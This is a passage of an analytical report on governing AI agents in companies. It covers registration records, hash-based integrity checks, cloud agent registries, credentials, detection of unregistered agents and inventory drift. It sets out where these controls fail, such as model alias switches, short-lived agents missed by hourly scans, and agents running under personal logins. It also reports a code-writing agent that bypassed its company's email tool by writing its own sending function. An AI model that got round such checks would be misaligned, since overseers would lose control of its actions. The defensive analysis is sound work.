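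### Deloitte's Specification

Deloitte's proposal for banks sets a higher standard, with a record called the "Specification". Besides the agent's technology and data, it covers the business process around the agent, the risks, the controls, and each decision a person or program has made about the agent, with the reasons. It links to the bank's existing lists of departments, legal entities and processes, and lasts as long as the agent does. People can sign it digitally, so they cannot later deny having approved something.

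Both people and programs can read the Specification, and later checks write to it. Risk assessment software reads the description and adds its findings. Software that proposes controls starts from those findings, and the release system looks for the approval. If the shop worked this way and the developer gave the email agent access to the returns database, the changed record could automatically trigger a new assessment.

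A record this detailed could easily be worse than the form it replaces, so Deloitte proposes a "Guidance Agent" to help the owner fill it in. Each risk assessor, whether human or software, states what information it needs, and the Guidance Agent merges the requests and removes duplicates. The head of logistics would then explain the use of customer addresses once, instead of separately for privacy and security. Agents would also inherit the assessment of the platform they run on. If the shop has already assessed its cloud email service, the record only has to cover how this agent uses it.

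Deloitte's test of a good record is whether human reviewers can decide from it alone. It argues that if they can't, a program that assesses risk couldn't either. That seems right, but the test is too weak by itself, because a reviewer can decide confidently from a record that is wrong. A bank could check for both inadequate and wrong records by having reviewers decide fifty cases from the record alone, then comparing their decisions with those from a full review that includes talking to the agent's owner.

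The Specification is a design by Deloitte, a consultancy, which gives no results from a bank that has used it. It is therefore unknown how often its test succeeds or how long owners spend on the record.

### Detecting a changed agent

Even an accurate record describes the agent only as it was on the day of registration. Kaptein and colleagues propose an integrity check that detects later changes using a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one.

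At registration, the system calculates the hash of the agent's definition and stores it in the record. Before the agent starts a task, a separate program called the policy engine recalculates the hash from the definition that is running. If the hashes match, the task can begin. If they differ, the engine rejects the agent until somebody registers the new version, which gets a new hash and replaces the old version.

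Suppose couriers keep failing to find addresses, and the developer adds a line to the prompt: "Include any notes the customer left with the order." The new hash doesn't match the stored one, so the next task doesn't start, and the developer has to register the agent again. The script drafts a new record with the same model, tools and permissions, and it can show a reviewer the one line that changed. The reviewer can then ask whether couriers should receive everything that customers write in their notes. Without the hash, probably nobody outside the logistics team would have heard about the edit.

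Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash and stop the agent. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. An organisation that makes 12,000 agent changes a year would have to re-register agents 12,000 times. Its release software could re-register every new version automatically, which would remove the queue of re-registrations. But a matching hash would then prove only that the running version had gone through the release software, and the organisation would need another check to assess the edit.

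Some changes to an agent don't change the hash. Model providers commonly offer a general name that points to their newest version and a dated name that points to a fixed one. If the shop's settings file contains the general name and the provider switches it to a new model, the file stays the same, so the hashes match and the engine lets the agent start. But with the same prompt, the new model may put more of a customer's notes into its emails than the old one did.

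The simplest remedy is to use the dated name. The shop then has to edit the settings file to change models, and the edit changes the hash. This works only if the provider leaves that version unchanged, and only until the provider retires it. If there is no dated name, the shop can run the same hundred test orders through the agent every night and compare the emails. This check is less exact because the emails will vary somewhat even when the model is the same, and somebody has to decide how much variation is suspicious.

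The same gap exists for a tool that another company runs, because the definition contains the tool's address, which stays the same when that company changes what the tool does. Permissions can also change in the cloud account without an edit to the agent's files, although the shop could include a list of them in the hash. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a code-writing agent that bypasses the email tool its company controls by writing its own function for sending email. A check at the start of a task cannot detect code the agent writes halfway through.

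The shop would also have to choose what counts as the definition. If it leaves out the tool code, a developer can rewrite a tool unnoticed, but if it includes a log file, the hash will differ at every start. The policy engine has to read the running definition itself, because if the agent's own software reported the hash, whoever edited the prompt could make the software send the old one.

Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments. Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that builds such an engine. Comparing hashes is an old and reliable technique, so the main unknown is how many harmless edits would stop agents in a real company.

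### What the cloud registries record

If the shop runs the agent on a large cloud platform, the platform may create a record automatically. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August, and the registry can automatically detect agents across all of an organisation's accounts (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* describes a similar registry. Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, its product for managing agents. The three registries differ in what they record automatically.

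| Registry | Recorded automatically | Declared by people | Agents built elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Agents on its AgentCore service, with an identifier, address, protocol and some sign-in settings | Descriptions and the company's own fields | People enter them, or the registry fetches details from the agent's address |
| Google Cloud | Agents on its Agent Runtime service and Google's built-in agents | Labels for agents on two other Google services; details the registry can't read | People enter them |
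| Microsoft | Copilot Studio agents, with name, description, creator, dates, connectors and data-protection policies | Details of custom agents | People enter them, or the registry copies them from four outside platforms |

An automatic entry can contain too little information for a reviewer to use. According to AWS's documentation, a detected agent gets a name made from "aws-autodetected", an account number, a region and a resource code. The detected fields don't include an owner, a purpose, a model or a data class. The shop would learn from such an entry that it has an agent running in Ireland, but not that the agent writes to couriers. People can add a better name and description, and later detection runs don't overwrite them.

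Microsoft can record more because people build these agents in Copilot Studio, which already holds the connectors that link an agent to systems such as a mailbox or a database. The record also includes the creator's email address, though the creator is not always the person who should be responsible for the agent.

Google's registry takes some of its information from developers. On two Google services, Cloud Run and Google Kubernetes Engine, developers have to mark a program as an agent before the registry will list it. If the agent uses Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents, the registry also reads its "agent card", a file that lists its skills. If the developer leaves an email skill off the card, the registry entry will omit it too. For other agents, Google Cloud warns that the registry cannot automatically capture their addresses, identities or skills.

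The registries also treat changes differently from the hash check. In AWS's registry, a change to a detected agent's protocol, sign-in settings or address produces a new draft of its record. The old record stays visible until someone approves the draft, unless the company has turned on automatic approval. The registry doesn't copy the agent's prompt or model, so the shop's edit about customer notes wouldn't change the record. It copies the version number only when it first detects the agent.

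Requiring approval for more changes can create friction for teams that update their agents often. InfoQ (2026) reported this problem in the preview release, where updating any record sent it back to draft for another approval.

In Copilot Studio, editing an agent's name or description updates the registry without re-registration, and adding a connector also triggers a new check against the company's data-loss rules. Rechecking only when access changes saves a lot of work, but it would let the edit about customer notes through, because the agent could already read them. Microsoft treats new Copilot Studio agents as pre-approved under company-wide policies, so administrators don't have to approve each one. However, an administrator must approve adding an agent to the organisation-wide catalogue and any later updates to it. Microsoft keeps the previous version available until the administrator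 decides on an update.

Registration is least automatic for agents built elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Register agents* tells customers to register agents by hand if they run on other companies' platforms or on the customer's own machines. AWS accepts entries for almost anything, and its *Key capabilities* mentions databases, agents on other protocols and any other resource whose fields the customer defines. But AWS automatically detects only agents on AgentCore, so an agent on a plain rented Amazon server needs a manual entry.

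Microsoft goes furthest with registry sync, which imports agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. According to its documentation, the function is in preview and an administrator starts each sync with a button, but scheduled syncs are planned. Microsoft (2026) planned the general release for July. Connecting to Amazon Bedrock creates a security risk, because the access key must carry permission to run and delete agents as well as list them, and anyone who stole the key could do the same.

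AWS's launch announcement quotes the chief information officer of Southwest Airlines, who credits the AWS registry with "complete visibility into what's deployed". The announcement gives no count of the airline's agents to support this claim. A registry of this kind can list every agent on one platform and still include few of a company's agents overall.

### Identifiers and credentials

Each of these registries uses its own format for agent identifiers. If the shop ran the email agent on Amazon's platform and copied the record into Microsoft's registry, the agent could end up with two identifiers, and a courier who received one of its emails could not look up either one.

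Some researchers have proposed identifiers that would work between organisations. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests one for each running instance of an AI system, with information attached for the people and systems that deal with it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending existing login standards so that a service can verify who authorised an agent and what it may do. Either would help the courier, but only if many companies adopted the same format. Within one company, an internal number is enough if the agent's record and its login both include it.

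Issuing credentials only to agents that have a record can make registration binding. Developers can easily forget a policy that tells them to register their agents, but they have a practical reason to register an agent if it can't reach the orders or send email without credentials.

The shop could set this up in the identity service, the system that issues logins. When a reviewer or an automated check approves the record, the identity service creates an identity with the record's number. At the start of each task, the agent requests an access token, a pass that expires after perhaps an hour. The service issues one only if the record is still approved and the hash matches. The database and the email system refuse any agent without a valid token. Withdrawing the record therefore also cuts off the agent's access, though its current token may keep working for up to an hour.

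Cloud platforms supply parts of this arrangement. According to Microsoft's documentation, every agent identity in Entra, its identity system, comes from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for requesting tokens. Microsoft requires each new blueprint and agent identity to have a sponsor, a user or group that can disable the identity. Administrators can also tag agents and base access rules on the tags. In Microsoft's example, only agents with HR approval can reach HR systems. The shop could similarly admit only agents tagged "registered".

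It would have to build that rule itself, because a record and an identity can exist separately in Microsoft's products. Semperis, a security company, registered one agent with an identity and another without. The registry accepted both and did not create an identity for the second. An identity can also exist without a record, since Microsoft warns that some older blueprints may not appear in the registry until somebody registers them.

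Approval in AWS's registry determines whether other people can find an agent, and developers who want to use the agent request credentials separately. Google's Cloud Run service blocks the deployment of a program that a developer has marked as an agent unless the program has an agent identity. But a developer can leave out the mark and deploy the same code as an ordinary program.

Microsoft retired an older registration interface on 15 June 2026. Its notice, *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, warned that agents registered only through that interface would "stop functioning" unless their owners registered them again. Enforcing registration this strictly is effective, but it can also stop useful agents because of a paperwork error. If the shop's registry breaks down, the shop must either stop every agent or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues face the same choice with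 their policy engine, and they consider stopping agents the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee.

Withholding credentials works only on agents that need credentials of their own. A developer who finds registration too slow can run the email agent under a personal login or with another program's key. The email system will accept the messages, and the registry will have no record of the agent.

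## Finding agents that nobody registered

Suppose the logistics developer runs the email agent as a Python script on a laptop, under a personal login, without registering it. The shop must find the agent before registering it. Discovery means searching devices, networks, logs and accounts for unregistered agents. The result should be an inventory of every agent, whether or not anybody declared it.

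A company may be running far more agents than it has registered. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that turned on discovery software from the security firm CrowdStrike in August and found 18,000 agents on its devices, of which it had approved 300. The figures come from CrowdStrike's president, who was launching the product, and CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unsanctioned.

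Such counts also depend on what counts as one agent. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent, so Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is a single entry even if it runs in 15 folders on one laptop. If a company approves a product once but counts every laptop that has it, 300 approvals could cover thousands of agents.

### Where to look

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
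|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections to known model services | Which program opened the connection; models that run on the laptop itself; laptops away from the office network |
| Installed software | AI products that have an installer | Scripts; whether anyone uses the product |
| Running processes | What a program is doing now, and for which user | Anything that isn't running during the scan |
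| Configuration files | Tools and model services that somebody set up for an agent, even an idle one | Agents without a standard settings file |
| Access grants | Outside services that an employee has let into a mailbox or other account | Agents that act under the employee's own login |
| Logs of model calls | Which application called which model, and when | Calls that no logging system records |

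Many companies already compare their network traffic with a catalog of online services. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an approved application and an unapproved script look identical on the network if they call the same model provider. At the shop, traffic from the developer's script could look just like traffic from the approved customer chatbot.

Encryption hides what an agent sends, but not the size and timing of its messages. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much size and timing reveal by trying 13 existing traffic analysis methods on 3,114 recorded agent runs. In 72.7% of test runs, the best method identified which of five kinds of task the agent was doing.

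The 13 methods were tested on separating 20 malicious runs from 189 harmless ones, so a method that called every run harmless would be 90.4% accurate. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One method, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 85% of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless runs. All the traffic came from agents, so the test doesn't show how well any method would distinguish agents from ordinary office traffic.

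Traffic can also reveal which agent somebody is using. Zhang, Deng and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), because an eavesdropper could infer personal details from the agents a person uses over time. An employer that collected the same data for compliance could infer those details too.

Searching for installed products is simpler. Microsoft's Defender security software has a preview feature that looks for a fixed list of local agents, more than 20 according to Microsoft. It also reads settings for MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Defender would find Claude Code on the developer's laptop but not the email script, which isn't a product and so isn't on the list.

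Access grants can reveal an agent that runs entirely in a supplier's cloud and leaves nothing on the laptop. When an employee lets an outside service read a mailbox, the company's identity service records that service and its permissions. But CrowdStrike's chief executive told Columbus that agents on employees' devices use the user's identity. Such an agent needs no grant of its own, and the shop's email log would show the developer as the sender of the agent's emails to couriers.

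Agents that employees build on cloud platforms need a separate search. Microsoft has an inventory that covers agents built with its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, as well as Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, but a company must first join Agent 365.

### Nine classes of agent

Canale and Soulis sort the agents on company computers into nine classes and the evidence these agents leave into six layers. The layers are the software's identity (such as its name and publisher), the processes it starts, its network connections, installation records, configuration, and traces of past use.

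| Class | Example | Where it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, processes, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
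| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six layers |
| Browsers and extensions that act for the user | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Processes, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers | Processes, configuration |

The developer's script is a home-made agent, one of the hardest kinds to find. On Canale and Soulis's test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A home-made Python agent left only a network connection and a command shell (a program that runs text commands), and both disappear when the script stops.

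### Behavioural twins

A detector could look for behaviour typical of agents instead of names, such as keeping a connection open to an outside service and running commands between messages. This might catch home-made agents that aren't in any catalog. Canale and Soulis argue that this method can't work alone, because ordinary developer tools behave in much the same way. For example, the command `npm install`, which adds packages to a JavaScript project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and can start a shell.

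To make the argument precise, they divide what a detector can observe about a program *p* into behaviour, β, and identity, ι:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

A program's behaviour includes the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity includes anything that names a product or service, such as a publisher or a website address. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way. If one twin is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program.

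One pair in the test consists of two Python scripts that are identical except for the address they contact. Both connect every five seconds and pass a command to a shell. The first connects to Anthropic's model service and the second to a public index of Python packages, so the second never contacts a model, but its processes and connections follow the same pattern.

Canale and Soulis call their statement trivial, and it follows directly from the definitions. Its practical importance depends on how many real programs come close to being twins. An agent may differ from ordinary automation in finer details, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed answer or the delay before a command follows it. The argument doesn't rule out a detector that measures these details, and Canale and Soulis tested only simple behavioural rules.

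Identity alone isn't enough either, since a chat program may connect to the same model service as an agent. Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that combines identity with behaviour. Its main rule for home-made agents looks for a process that connects to a model and has started a shell or another program that can run commands. It recognises models and products from a catalog of 184 model services and 39 known tools. It also checks the other layers, including settings and traces of past use.

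The main rule suits coding agents better than the shop's email agent, which can look up orders and send emails without starting another program. Agent Detector would probably have to rely only on the email agent's connection to its model provider. It treats a connection as fairly good evidence if the provider reserves certain addresses for its model service, as Anthropic does, but as weak evidence if the provider shares its addresses with unrelated websites. Whether the shop finds the agent could therefore depend on which company's model the developer chose.

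### A test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis ran 24 small scenarios on a single Windows laptop. Twelve were synthetic agents, most of which kept both a connection and a shell open. The agents that contacted real model services used an invalid key, so the services refused every request. Three scenarios were AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server with no model attached. The other nine were harmless: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a program that had inherited an AI-related setting from the user's account.

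Agent Detector scanned three times during each scenario, which lasted about half a minute. Canale and Soulis ran every scenario five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They compared Agent Detector with a search for known program names and with two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that had both an encrypted web connection and a shell, while the broad rule flagged any program that had both.

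The results below are for an ordinary user and count a scenario as flagged if that happened in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless scenarios flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Elsewhere on the laptop, the broad rule flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders.

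Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Two of the agents were found in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Earlier versions missed four agents and wrongly flagged the program with the inherited setting. Canale and Soulis fixed these errors after seeing the results, so those five scenarios show that the fixes work, but not how well Agent Detector would do on new cases.

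The test is also too small to rank the detectors. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found is 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and 52% to 98% for the broad rule.

The false-alarm result is even less certain. Nine scenarios produced no false alarms, but even if they had been a random sample of office software, which they were not, the true rate could be as high as about a third. A company that scanned 5,000 laptops eight times a day would run 40,000 scans daily. A rate of one false alarm per thousand scans would mean 40 a day, and nine scenarios are too few to distinguish that rate from zero.

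A test on one laptop with synthetic agents also can't show how many unregistered agents a typical company has, or how many of them are home-made. Canale and Soulis propose a field study to find out.

### What an hourly scan misses

Agent Detector is designed to run every hour, but in the test it scanned within seconds of each agent's start, when the evidence was fresh. Real agents often pause between calls. To measure the effect of these pauses, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector scanned 40 times at random intervals and reported the agent in 15 of those scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

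A detection rate of about one scan in three may be good enough for an agent that works all day. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of finding it, eight scans would all miss it only about 2% of the time. But an agent that runs for five minutes a day has a one-in-twelve chance of running during an hourly scan, so the chance of detecting it would be about 3% a day. Canale and Soulis also tried an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and Agent Detector missed it.

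The 38% figure applies to a provider with reserved addresses. For other providers, Agent Detector has to match the address to the website names that the computer recently looked up, which Windows keeps for only a few minutes. Canale and Soulis ran twelve trials in which an agent kept one connection open for six minutes. After 295 seconds, Agent Detector could no longer link any of the connections to a model provider. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent like this.

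More frequent scans would help with some of these gaps and would use little processor time. A scan took 154 milliseconds at the median and used 406 milliseconds of processor time. Hourly scans would therefore use less than ten seconds of processor time a day, and scans every five minutes would use about two minutes.

Software that records events continuously could catch even very short runs. Windows can log each new process, connection and website lookup, and a rule could flag a process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis did not test this approach. It would produce far more data to store, and it would not reveal an agent installed but not yet run.

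### Matching logs against the registry

A scan of laptops won't find an agent that runs on a server, but the agent's calls to a model may appear in a log. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, describe a compliance platform that compares such logs with the registry:

1. At regular intervals, a program fetches recent entries from LangSmith and Datadog, two services that record applications' calls to models.
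2. It looks up the source of each entry in the registry.
3. If the source is unknown, the program creates a provisional record with the status "PENDING_REVIEW".
4. It also gives an administrator the task of reviewing the system and formally registering it, with an owner and a risk tier.

The platform records every search, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can confirm that the searches happened. At the shop, if the platform found an unknown source called "courier-mail-test", it would create a nearly empty record and a task for somebody to find out whose it is.

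Bandara and colleagues built the platform and evaluated it in April 2026 on one workspace, belonging to a company they call Acme Financial Services. The platform found one undeclared system, a custom classification model in production with no owner or risk class, by listing the active models in the company's Amazon Bedrock account. This result supports comparing cloud accounts with the registry, but a classification model isn't an agent, and Bandara and colleagues report no unregistered agent found through logs.

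Log searches can miss unregistered agents, because a developer who doesn't register an agent may not connect it to a logging service either. The shop could route all model calls on its company account through one gateway that logs them, but this would still miss calls that employees make through private accounts.

Logs can also contain more personal data than the search needs. In the same evaluation, the platform checked 2,847 log entries and found 43 email addresses, 112 full names and other personal details. Bandara and colleagues say the platform reads only metadata and never takes in personal data from the content of the calls. That is hard to reconcile with this check, because finding names in text requires reading it.

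CrowdStrike goes further than creating a provisional record. In a demonstration that Columbus describes, its software found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service without human involvement. This fills the inventory quickly, but it could give an agent credentials before anybody has decided what the agent is for. Waiting for a review is safer if the company limits what the agent can do in the meantime. If pending agents keep all their access indefinitely, their owners have little reason to complete the record. The shop could give the owner two weeks to complete it and then cut off the agent's access.

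Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose the most ambitious design in *Governing at Machine Speed*, a system that would continuously scan network traffic, calls to online services, access grants, browser extensions and links between business applications. It would recognise unknown AI systems by patterns such as response times and register them automatically. These patterns are finer than the simple rules that Canale and Soulis tested, so they might distinguish some agents from similar software. But Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not built a prototype and have no performance data, so their target of covering more than 95% of a company's AI systems is untested.

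### When unapproved tools create more tools

Canale and Soulis worry that unapproved software will spread faster once agents can produce it. An employee's agent may write scripts, schedule automations and install MCP servers that nobody has approved. They call these products artifacts. Some artifacts, such as an automation that calls a model, might go on to create others without a person being involved. Canale and Soulis describe the growth with this equation:

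X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month *t*, and A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees adds ρ artifacts a month through their agents. A share δ of all artifacts disappears each month, because the company retires them or people abandon them. A share φ of artifacts can create others, and each artifact in that share creates σ new ones a month.

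Canale and Soulis chose illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10. With these values, if all 1,000 employees at a company use unapproved agents and 10,000 artifacts already exist, the employees' agents add 500 artifacts in one month and the existing artifacts add 1,000. If 15% of existing artifacts disappear each month (δ = 0.15), the losses equal the additions and the total stays at 10,000, or 10 per employee. If only 5% disappear (δ = 0.05), the total rises by 1,000 in the first month and 1,050 in the second, and the monthly increase keeps growing.

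When everybody uses an unapproved agent and δ is greater than σφ, the number per employee settles at

ρ / (δ − σφ) = 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10

The result is very sensitive to the retirement rate near 0.10. A rate of 0.11 would give 50 artifacts per employee, and 0.20 would give 5. At 0.10 or below, the number would grow without limit.

None of these values comes from data, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. They cite a study by the security company Snyk, which found MCP servers in about half of nearly 10,000 developer environments. The study shows that agents' tools are common, but not that artifacts create more artifacts by themselves. If σ were zero, even a retirement rate of 0.05 would hold the total at 10 per employee. The equation also leaves out anything that would slow growth in a real company, such as limited computing budgets or a shortage of useful tasks.

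The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting. A company has to find an artifact before it can deliberately retire it. It can also offer approved alternatives so that fewer employees use unapproved agents, or restrict what agents can install.

### Informing employees instead of blocking them

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the tools it found, marks each one as approved or not, and links to the company's AI policy. It doesn't block the agent. The user has to tick a box to close the window, and the computer logs the acknowledgement. The window reappears after every hourly scan until the agent is removed.

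Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this choice. Blocking may push people towards personal devices, where the company can detect even less. Most employees who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. And companies already have other software that can block programs and websites.

The second reason is open to doubt. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by Gillespie and colleagues, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI at work. Some of them presumably knew or suspected that their employer would object. People could also start closing an hourly window without reading it. The test measured only detection, not whether anyone registered or removed an agent after seeing the notice.

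A notice is also a weak response to serious risks. If the developer's script is sending details of customers' hospital stays to couriers, the shop should stop it first and explain afterwards. For a coding assistant that handles no customer data, a notice and a simple way to register may be enough.

Silent discovery avoids the interruptions, but employees aren't told about it. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's guidance that "end users are not notified or affected" by its scans of local agents.

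Either approach monitors people at work. Agent Detector never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and it records that a key for a model service exists but not the key itself. Even so, hourly findings about one person form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. A company therefore has to decide how long to keep the findings and who may search them.

European data protection law also applies. Canale and Soulis suggest that an employer would typically rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, not on consent, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Ticking the box therefore confirms that the employee received the information, but it doesn't count as consent to monitoring. They also advise companies to assume they need a formal assessment of how monitoring affects employees' privacy. In France, an employer must tell staff about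 a monitoring tool before using it to collect information about them, and a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council.

Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent phase, in which the software reports its findings but shows no windows, so the company can count false alarms before interrupting anyone. In France, the company would still have to announce the scans first. The announcement might prompt the logistics developer to register the email agent before the first scan, though nobody has measured how often announcements have this effect.

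## Keeping the inventory accurate over time

Suppose the online shop has finished its first search and combined the results with its registry. The inventory starts to go out of date the next day, as agents and their permissions change. The shop has to decide what one entry stands for before it can tell how inaccurate the inventory has become.

### What counts as one agent

In a made-up example, 500 employees use a coding assistant. Each employee opens four sessions a day, and in each session the assistant starts five helper agents, which search files or run tests for a few minutes and then stop.

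| Unit | Count | What the company can govern | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | The contract, the version, whether anyone may use it | Differences between users |
| User | 500 | Each person's permissions and added tools | Which session took an action |
| Session or helper | 12,000 a day | Single actions and what started them | Very little, but nobody can review this many |

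If the company counts products, its single entry for the assistant won't change when somebody connects it to the payroll database. But the company can't ask people to register every helper either. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out that an agent may exist for only one task, and argue that if a person has to register each one first, people will skip the step or run their agents outside the system. Both work at Aurite AI, which builds control software for agents.

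An inventory needs a unit of counting that software can look up. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, discusses whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. That may suit a court, but software can't look up these bundles because, as the paper notes, people have to infer an AI's psychology from its behaviour.

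Permissions are probably a better guide. The company could keep one record for the standard setup and add another whenever an employee gives the assistant a new tool or more access. If 460 people use the standard setup and 40 have each added something, there are 41 records to review. The helpers don't need their own records if the parent's record limits what they may do and a log links each helper to its parent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a similar arrangement, which pairs a stable identity record that covers the right to create sub-agents with short-lived, narrow permissions.

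The US government has had the same problem with its AI inventories. Federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI "use cases", which are applications of AI to a particular need and often aren't agents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found a single entry for a tool that was first used to help select tax returns for research audits and that two other units now use to choose whom to audit for noncompliance. The IRS considered this one use case because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could weigh the risks of each use. GAO has the better argument, because approving a tool for research doesn't settle whether it should be used to pick people for noncompliance audits.

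Common commercial products get even less detail. In 2025, agencies reported them in a separate file, giving one answer for each type of task. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot there, but the file had no questions about the data or oversight involved. Some of these tools have many users. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes an official saying that more than three-quarters of the larger agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

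### How a correct record goes out of date

A record that was correct in January can be wrong by June even if nobody falsified it. At the shop, the head of logistics might take another job while the email agent's record still names that person as owner. A developer might give the agent access to the returns database for one urgent task and forget to remove it. The model provider might also replace the model without changing its name, which a hash check would not detect.

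To limit this drift, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a new approval or narrower permissions whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's format changes, or the agent delegates work to a sub-agent.

An agent can keep its access after a company stops using it. If the shop switches to a courier's own booking system, the logistics team may stop running the email agent but leave its service identity active. Anyone who stole its credentials could still read the customer table, and the theft might go unnoticed because nobody expects the agent to be doing anything. IF4IT's practice guide, *Establish and Maintain the AI Agents Inventory*, describes such an agent as unmonitored rather than retired, and advises companies to treat leftover credentials as a sign of an agent they have lost track of.

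When staff leave, a company can also lose track of the reasons behind a record. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small business programmes, found that the Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why there had been none before, because the responsible staff had changed and the documentation was missing.

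### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to have each agent's record and credentials expire after, say, six months unless somebody renews them. This works even when the owner has left and nobody remembers the agent, but it will also stop useful agents. With 2,000 agents, the company would need 4,000 renewals a year. If owners missed 3% of them, 120 working agents would stop each year, or about one every three days. Warnings would reduce that number if they went to someone still at the company.

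Owner re-confirmation means asking a named person whether the record is still right and the agent is still needed. At 15 minutes each, 4,000 confirmations take 1,000 hours, less than one reviewer's working year. The main weakness is that a busy owner can click "yes" without looking. The shop could make this harder by showing the owner something specific, such as that the agent has not sent an email since March, and could also check a random sample of the answers. IF4IT suggests reviewing agents with more authority more often, and treating an owner's failure to confirm as a finding in itself.

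The third remedy is a program that reads each agent's actual permissions, tools, model name and last activity every night and reports any difference from the record. It can't check whether the business still approves of the agent's purpose or whether the named owner accepts responsibility. It may also take more staff time than it seems to. If 1% of 2,000 records produced a false mismatch each night, and each took 15 minutes to check, staff would spend five hours a day on them, or about 1,800 hours a year, which is more than the confirmations take.

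Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing several sources, such as code, deployments and credentials. An agent that appears in code but hasn't been deployed is harmless, while a running program with a credential that matches no known code is much more worrying. They have written the comparison as a library but not yet added it to their running system, and they report no measured results.

A company can also require evidence at each stage of an agent's life. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), the registry doesn't let an agent move into production or be promoted without evaluation results. The proof of concept covers six agents, too few to show how burdensome the rule would be across thousands.

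A company has to keep funding whichever remedy it picks. The IRS used to review each inventory entry for quality, which meant meeting the people responsible for the use case. It suspended the reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, and officials then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit.

### What companies say about their inventories

The most quoted figure comes from *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. It reports that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. Another 32% have records that don't update in real time, 32% plan to build a registry within a year, 8% have none and 9% are unsure. These add up to 102%, possibly because of rounding.

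Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey and says it ran in September and October 2025. The sample was 285 IT and security professionals, according to the trade-press article *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*. The 21% is therefore about 60 people, and even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from 16% to 26%.

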